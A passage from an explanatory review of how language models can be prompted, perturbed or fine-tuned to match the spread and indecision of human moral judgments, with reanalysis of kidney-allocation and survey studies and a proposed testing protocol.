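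The kidney study shows that matching how often people flip a coin is different from matching when they do. After training on human answers, the models of Dickerson and colleagues began to ask for coin flips. But more than 60 per cent of those flips came in cases where the person had named a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flipped 30 per cent of the time, as in the pilot, then 30 per cent of a model's flips would match a person's even if it placed them at random. The models' match rate of under 40 per cent is at best a small improvement on that.

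Part of this failure may be unavoidable. The models had to predict what individual people did without information about which person was answering, and in the coin group about one person in five never flipped at all. If every case had the same 30 per cent chance of a flip, even a model using that exact probability could not have done better than 30 per cent. Dickerson and colleagues don't report how well one person's flips would predict another's, so it isn't clear how much better the models could have done.

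Comparing shares question by question avoids this problem. Suppose 5 per cent of people flip on one question and 55 per cent on another, while the model flips on 30 per cent of runs for both. Its overall rate matches the human average, but it is off by 25 percentage points on each question. A model with good placement would flip rarely on the first question and often on the second, regardless of who was answering.

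A model may have some information about placement that doesn't show in its answers. Kamath and colleagues found that Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning on items that people disagreed about more (rank correlation 0.50). The correlations were weaker, from 0.14 to 0.36, for the other models where they could measure this. Reasoning length is a crude signal, and disagreement between people is not the same as indecision within a person, but the result suggests that a model can treat contested questions differently while still answering them decisively.

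### A fair test

A comparison that takes these problems into account could follow seven steps:

1. State which of the four targets the test measures, and name the population. If the aim is to describe people, ask for predicted shares. If it is to judge the model's own decisions, explain why human choices are a good standard for them.
2. Give people and the model the same questions and the same possible answers, including a way to report indecision. Vary the order of the options for both.
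3. Include some questions with an obvious answer, so that a model that is undecided about everything does badly.
4. Report how the model's percentages were obtained, the temperature and the number of runs. Count refusals and answers outside the list as a separate category. Jo left such answers out in one test, and an untrained model that almost never gave a listed answer had a total variation of about 0.5, when a complete mismatch should score 1.
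5. Recruit a second group of people, as large as the number of model runs, and measure their distance from the first group in the same way.
6. Report the distance for each question, the overall rate of indecision, and how much the undecided cases overlap compared with chance. Break the results down by groups of people only where each group is large enough, and state its size.
7. Before calling a mismatch an error by the model, check whether people's answers contain carelessness or prejudice that the model should not reproduce.

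## Prompting and training a model to match human indecision

The easiest way to learn from a model how people would answer a question is to change the prompt. One can ask the model what share of people would choose each answer, instead of asking it the question many times and counting the results.

### Asking for the spread of human answers

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared these approaches on two sets of human data. In the first, 727 Americans rated short moral scenarios, 144 in all, from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The second came from a survey of 38 beliefs about family life in 32 countries. The main analysis used the 36 survey questions with fixed answer options.

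They obtained the models' distributions in several ways, including these:

- Repeated answers: the model answers 500 times at temperature 1, and software counts the answers.
- Mean and spread: the model estimates the average human answer and the standard deviation, and software turns these into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.
- Stated proportions: the model estimates what share of people would give each answer.

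The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The survey rows pool the answers from all countries.

| Data and model | Repeated answers | Mean and spread | Stated proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Scenarios, GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Scenarios, GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Scenarios, Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
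| Survey, GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Repeated answers did worst in every row. This comparison is not quite fair for the scenarios, because the repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating while the other prompts asked how people would rate the scenario. The survey is a fairer test because its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's repeated answers were still four times as far from the human answers as the proportions it stated.

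Some of the remaining distance in the scenarios is due to chance. When Dillion and colleagues split the human raters into halves, the two averages for a scenario typically differed by 0.23 points, as expected with about 90 raters per scenario. With that many raters, even a model that gave the true shares would score around 0.09. GPT-5 scored 0.27, well above that, so its estimates, though useful, were far from exact.

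The best prompt wording depends on the model. Qwen returned usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and two of the other models did better when they had to give only a mean and a standard deviation. Llama also answered the survey as if it were each real participant, based on details such as age, sex and religion. This reduced its distance to the human answers from 0.55 to 0.37, but having it state proportions reduced the distance to 0.24 and took only one request per question.

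The models could also predict, to some extent, which scenarios would divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the real values, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 for the two older GPT models. The models' confidence in their own ratings predicted their errors poorly. GPT-5's confidence was almost unrelated to the size of its errors (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini made larger errors when it was more confident. However, GPT-5's stated proportions were closer to the human ones when it was more confident.

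All these results concern disagreement. The international survey lets people answer "can't choose", but the comparison covered only the answers on the scale. In the scenarios, a rating of 0 could come from someone who was torn or from someone who thought the act morally neutral. A prompt could ask what share of people would flip a coin between two patients, but Dillion and colleagues did not test such questions. They also caution that their results don't show how models behave when the models make the decision themselves.

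### Adding noise to the model

Another approach changes how the model computes its answer without changing what it has learned. Dropout switches off randomly chosen connections in a network. Engineers normally use it during training to discourage memorisation. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, applied it while 32 open models were answering. They dropped 5 or 10 per cent of the attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others.

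The questions came from the Moral Machine, a survey about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model has to choose which of two groups dies. Kwon and colleagues varied nine features, such as the people's ages and the size of the groups, and read the models' probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly.

They divided the entropy of these choices, which is at most 1 when there are two options, into two parts.

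- Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average probability over all cases.
- Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual cases.
- Mutual information is the first minus the second, and it measures how much the answer varies from case to case.

Suppose a model gives option 1 a probability of 0.9 in each of two cases. Total and conditional entropy are both 0.47, and mutual information is 0. If the probability in the second case changes to 0.1, the model favors the other option in that case. The average probability becomes 0.5 and total entropy rises to 1, but conditional entropy remains 0.47 because the model still gives one option a probability of 0.9 in each case.

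Dropout had this kind of effect, raising total entropy and mutual information while leaving conditional entropy almost unchanged. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in overconfidence, but on average the models were no less decisive about individual cases. Some of the extra variation between cases may be noise, since dropout can disturb each case differently.

With 10 per cent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. The score compares nine average effects, such as how much being young raises a person's chance of being spared, so a model can improve its score without judging any case better. Suppose youth raises that chance by 20 percentage points in people's answers and by 80 in the model's. Replacing half of the model's answers with random picks would reduce its effect to 40 points and the gap from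 60 points to 20. The study needed a comparison with a model whose answers had been mixed with random picks.

This shrinkage doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B, which at first tended to save the smaller group, favoured the larger one with dropout. Random picks alone would not reverse a preference. Kwon and colleagues also asked three people to judge 100 cases and compared their average choices with those of Qwen3-1.7B, the model that had improved most. The mean squared error fell from 0.369 to 0.263. But if the choices are coded as 0 and 1, even the improved model did worse than one that always answered "50 per cent", which would have an error of at most 0.25.

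The models' confidence gives more direct evidence of whether they distinguish hard cases from easy ones. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less certain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both issues. Better agreement with the nine averages therefore doesn't show that a model is less confident in harder cases. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout can make agreement worse on particular features, and would prefer models to learn uncertainty from their training data.

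### Fine-tuning on kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach human indecision to four open models. They trained them on answers that McElfresh and colleagues had collected from 132 people who could flip a coin and another 132 who had to name a patient. Each person had judged 40 pairs. The first 30 answers were used for training (3,960 examples per group) and the last 10 for testing, so the test used new cases judged by the same people.

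The training used low-rank adapters, which keep the model's original weights fixed and add a small learned correction to each large table of weights. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. At the rank used here, 32, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 262,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. The models went through the examples once.

The table shows the percentage of test answers that each model predicted correctly. The last two rows show small conventional classifiers trained only on the kidney data.

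| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin available, before | Coin available, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Training clearly helped, but a large language model did no better than a decision tree. With 1,320 test answers, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best language model and the two classifiers are hard to rank when the coin is available. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the language models because Dickerson and colleagues generally used a temperature of 1. If they did so here, the language models sometimes gave a less probable answer, while the classifiers always gave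 their most probable one.

Much of the improvement came from changes in which patients the models chose, not from coin flips. Before training, the models favoured lighter drinkers less often than people did, and training brought them close to the human rate. They also began to choose patients with fewer dependants less often, as people do. Such changes alone raised the forced-choice scores by 15 to 19 points.

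After training, over 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75 per cent of the people's flips. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training made the models express indecision without fully teaching them when it was appropriate.

### Checking the misplaced coin flips

Those two percentages are hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of test answers in which people flipped. The paper doesn't give it, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. The untrained models never flipped, so they got every human flip wrong. Qwen's accuracy was 58.0 per cent when people had to choose a patient and 45.2 per cent when they could flip instead. If it was equally good at predicting the people who could flip but didn't, then people named a patient in 45.2/58.0, or 78 per cent, of cases and flipped in the other 22 per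 cent. The same calculation gives 19, 25 and 26 per cent for the other three models, and the average across all four is about 23 per cent. The true figure could be higher if people flipped on the harder choices, because their remaining answers would have been easier to predict.

People flipped in 23 per cent of cases, so if a model flipped at random, 23 per cent of its flips would match a person's. If the tuned models' match rate was close to the upper limit of 40 per cent, they did about 1.7 times as well as chance, which would be a real but modest ability to find the cases where people hesitate. They caught only a quarter of the human flips, so they would also have flipped less often than people, in roughly 14 per cent of cases.

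Even if a model had the exact share of people who would flip on each pair, it would misplace many of its flips because it has no information about who is answering. Its placement improves when pairs differ in difficulty, but less than one might expect. Suppose 6 per cent of people would flip on each pair in one half of the set and 40 per cent on each pair in the other half, so that the average is again 23 per cent, and the model flips with these probabilities. In 100 pairs of each kind, the model and the person would each flip 46 times on average. Their flips would coincide an average of 0.36 times in the first group (100 × 0.06 × 0.06) and 16 times in the second (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). The person would therefore not flip on 64 per cent of the pairs where the model did, and the model would miss 64 per cent of the person's flips.

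The published figures could therefore come from models that had learned a good deal about placement or almost nothing. A better test would group the test pairs by the probability that the model gave to a flip. If people flipped in about 10 per cent of the pairs where the model gave 0.1, and in about 40 per cent where it gave 0.4, the model would have learned when people hesitate. The log score would also work, because it doesn't require several human answers to the same pair. In this dataset each person saw a different random set of pairs, so most pairs probably have only one answer.

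Training a separate model for each person seems to improve predictions. In a separate experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on that person's other 20. When people had the option to flip a coin, the models predicted 71 and 76 per cent of answers correctly, respectively, compared with 64 and 67 per cent for the versions trained on everyone together. The comparison is rough because the split between training and test answers differed. But a fifth of the people never flipped the coin, and a model trained on one person can learn that quickly.

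A difference in scoring may explain why this accuracy looks inconsistent with McElfresh and colleagues' finding that a network fitted to 20 answers did badly. They measured the probability that the network gave to each answer, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than counting correct answers does.

With the coin available, putting a person's 20 answers into the prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 47 to 54 per cent in tests by Dickerson and colleagues, but GPT-4o fell from 48 to 44 and DeepSeek-V3 from 48 to 43. A decision tree could find a pattern in the people's answers, so the data can't be the reason GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed to improve.

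### Training on shares instead of single answers

The ordinary training objective already teaches a model to match the distribution of human choices, as long as the training data keep everyone's answers. Dickerson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that capturing moral uncertainty may need an objective that does this explicitly.

Suppose 50 of 100 people choose A, 30 flip a coin and 20 choose B, and the model gives the coin a probability of 0.1. Training on one person's answer raises the raw score of that answer in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its own probability. The 30 coin-flip answers raise the coin's score by 0.9 each, or 27 in total, and the other 70 answers lower it by 0.1 each, or 7 in total. The coin's score therefore rises overall, and the increases and decreases cancel only when the model gives the coin a probability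 of 0.3.

Engineers can lose these shares before or after training. If they reduce the 100 answers to a majority label before training, the model learns that A is always right. If they keep all the answers but always take the model's most probable response, the coin never appears as an answer, even though the model has learned the coin's share correctly.

A soft label puts the shares into a single training example, with a target of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for the coin and 0.2 for B. For one question, the average loss is the same as for the 100 separate answers, so the same model is ideal for both. Soft labels make training less noisy, because each step pushes the model towards the shares rather than towards one person's answer. A large model that sees the same individual answers many times can also memorise them and become too confident.

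Soft labels need several answers to the same question, so a fixed number of answers covers fewer questions. The 3,960 kidney answers could have come from 132 pairs with 30 answers each. The share of flips on each pair would then have had a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but the data would have covered far fewer kinds of patient. The wider range may well be more useful for training, but repeated questions are better for testing because they show how far each predicted share is from the human one.

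#### New questions, new topics and side effects

Jo trained a small model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on soft labels. One dataset had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, of which he used 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent for the final test. The Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers averaged 0.22 before training. It fell to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so very little of the improvement came from memorising particular questions.

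Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. The trained model came close to this without access to the answers to the new questions. Unlike adjusting the temperature, training can change which answer the model gives the highest probability. The test may have been fairly easy, though. Opinion surveys often repeat a question for a series of subjects, such as what priority the government should give to each, and a random split would put some of a series in training and the rest in the test.

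The second dataset, made up of open-ended questions, was harder. It came from the quiz show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer a prompt such as "Besides books, name something people read". Jo trained the model on 10 per cent of the 8,714 questions. Because an answer can take several tokens, he converted the share of people giving each answer into a tree of probabilities for each next token. He gave the first token extra weight because every later one depends on it. On new questions, the total variation distance fell by 0.07, to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent.

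Training on one topic carried over to others only when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. The model remained coherent on unrelated tasks, but the version trained on *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities. Jo concludes that the effects of such training are unpredictable and unstable. His evidence comes from one very small model, and larger ones may be less fragile, but anyone who trains a model to match human indecision about kidneys should check how it behaves on other tasks.

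#### Why the spread narrows in ordinary models too

Language models' answers vary less than people's, and so do the answers of any model that gives the single best prediction for each case. Suppose half of a group rates an act −2 and the other half rates it 2. A standard regression, which minimises the squared error, predicts 0 for everyone. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0, although no single number could have predicted the group better.

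The same happens with categories. The decision tree in the kidney study reports the most common answer in each group of similar training cases. If 30 per cent of people flip a coin in every such group and more than 30 per cent choose A, the tree never flips. Its stored counts still contain the 30 per cent, so a lack of coin flips in its output would not show that it had failed to learn that rate. Researchers who compare the spread of a language model's answers with that of a classifier should therefore compare the two models' probabilities, or sample from both.

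### Abstaining when people would disagree

A system can also use its estimate of human opinion to decide when to abstain. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this for tasks where annotators often disagree, such as detecting hate speech. The method measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of labels from crowd workers, and uses it to help decide whether to abstain, whereas the usual approach is to abstain when the model's own confidence is low. It matched or outperformed existing methods on detecting hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

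Suppose 55 per cent of crowd workers would label a post hateful and 45 per cent would not. A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 95 per cent has a total variation distance of 0.40 from them, so it may be overconfident on a contested question. A model that gives it 55 per cent has a distance of zero, but the post is just as contested. An abstention rule for such cases therefore has to use the predicted disagreement as well as the distance.

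A model can predict that people will disagree without predicting that they will be undecided. Suppose it estimates that in one kidney case 48 per cent of people would choose patient A, 48 per cent would choose patient B and 4 per cent would flip a coin. In another case, it estimates that 10 per cent would choose each patient and 80 per cent would flip. The entropy is 1.20 bits in the first case and 0.92 in the second. A system that abstained above 1 bit would send the first case to a committee, whose members would probably have firm and opposite views, and would decide the second itself. That may be the right policy if the aim is to respect disagreement. If the aim is to flip a coin where most people would, the system should use the predicted share of flips, which a line of ordinary code outside the model can compare with a threshold.
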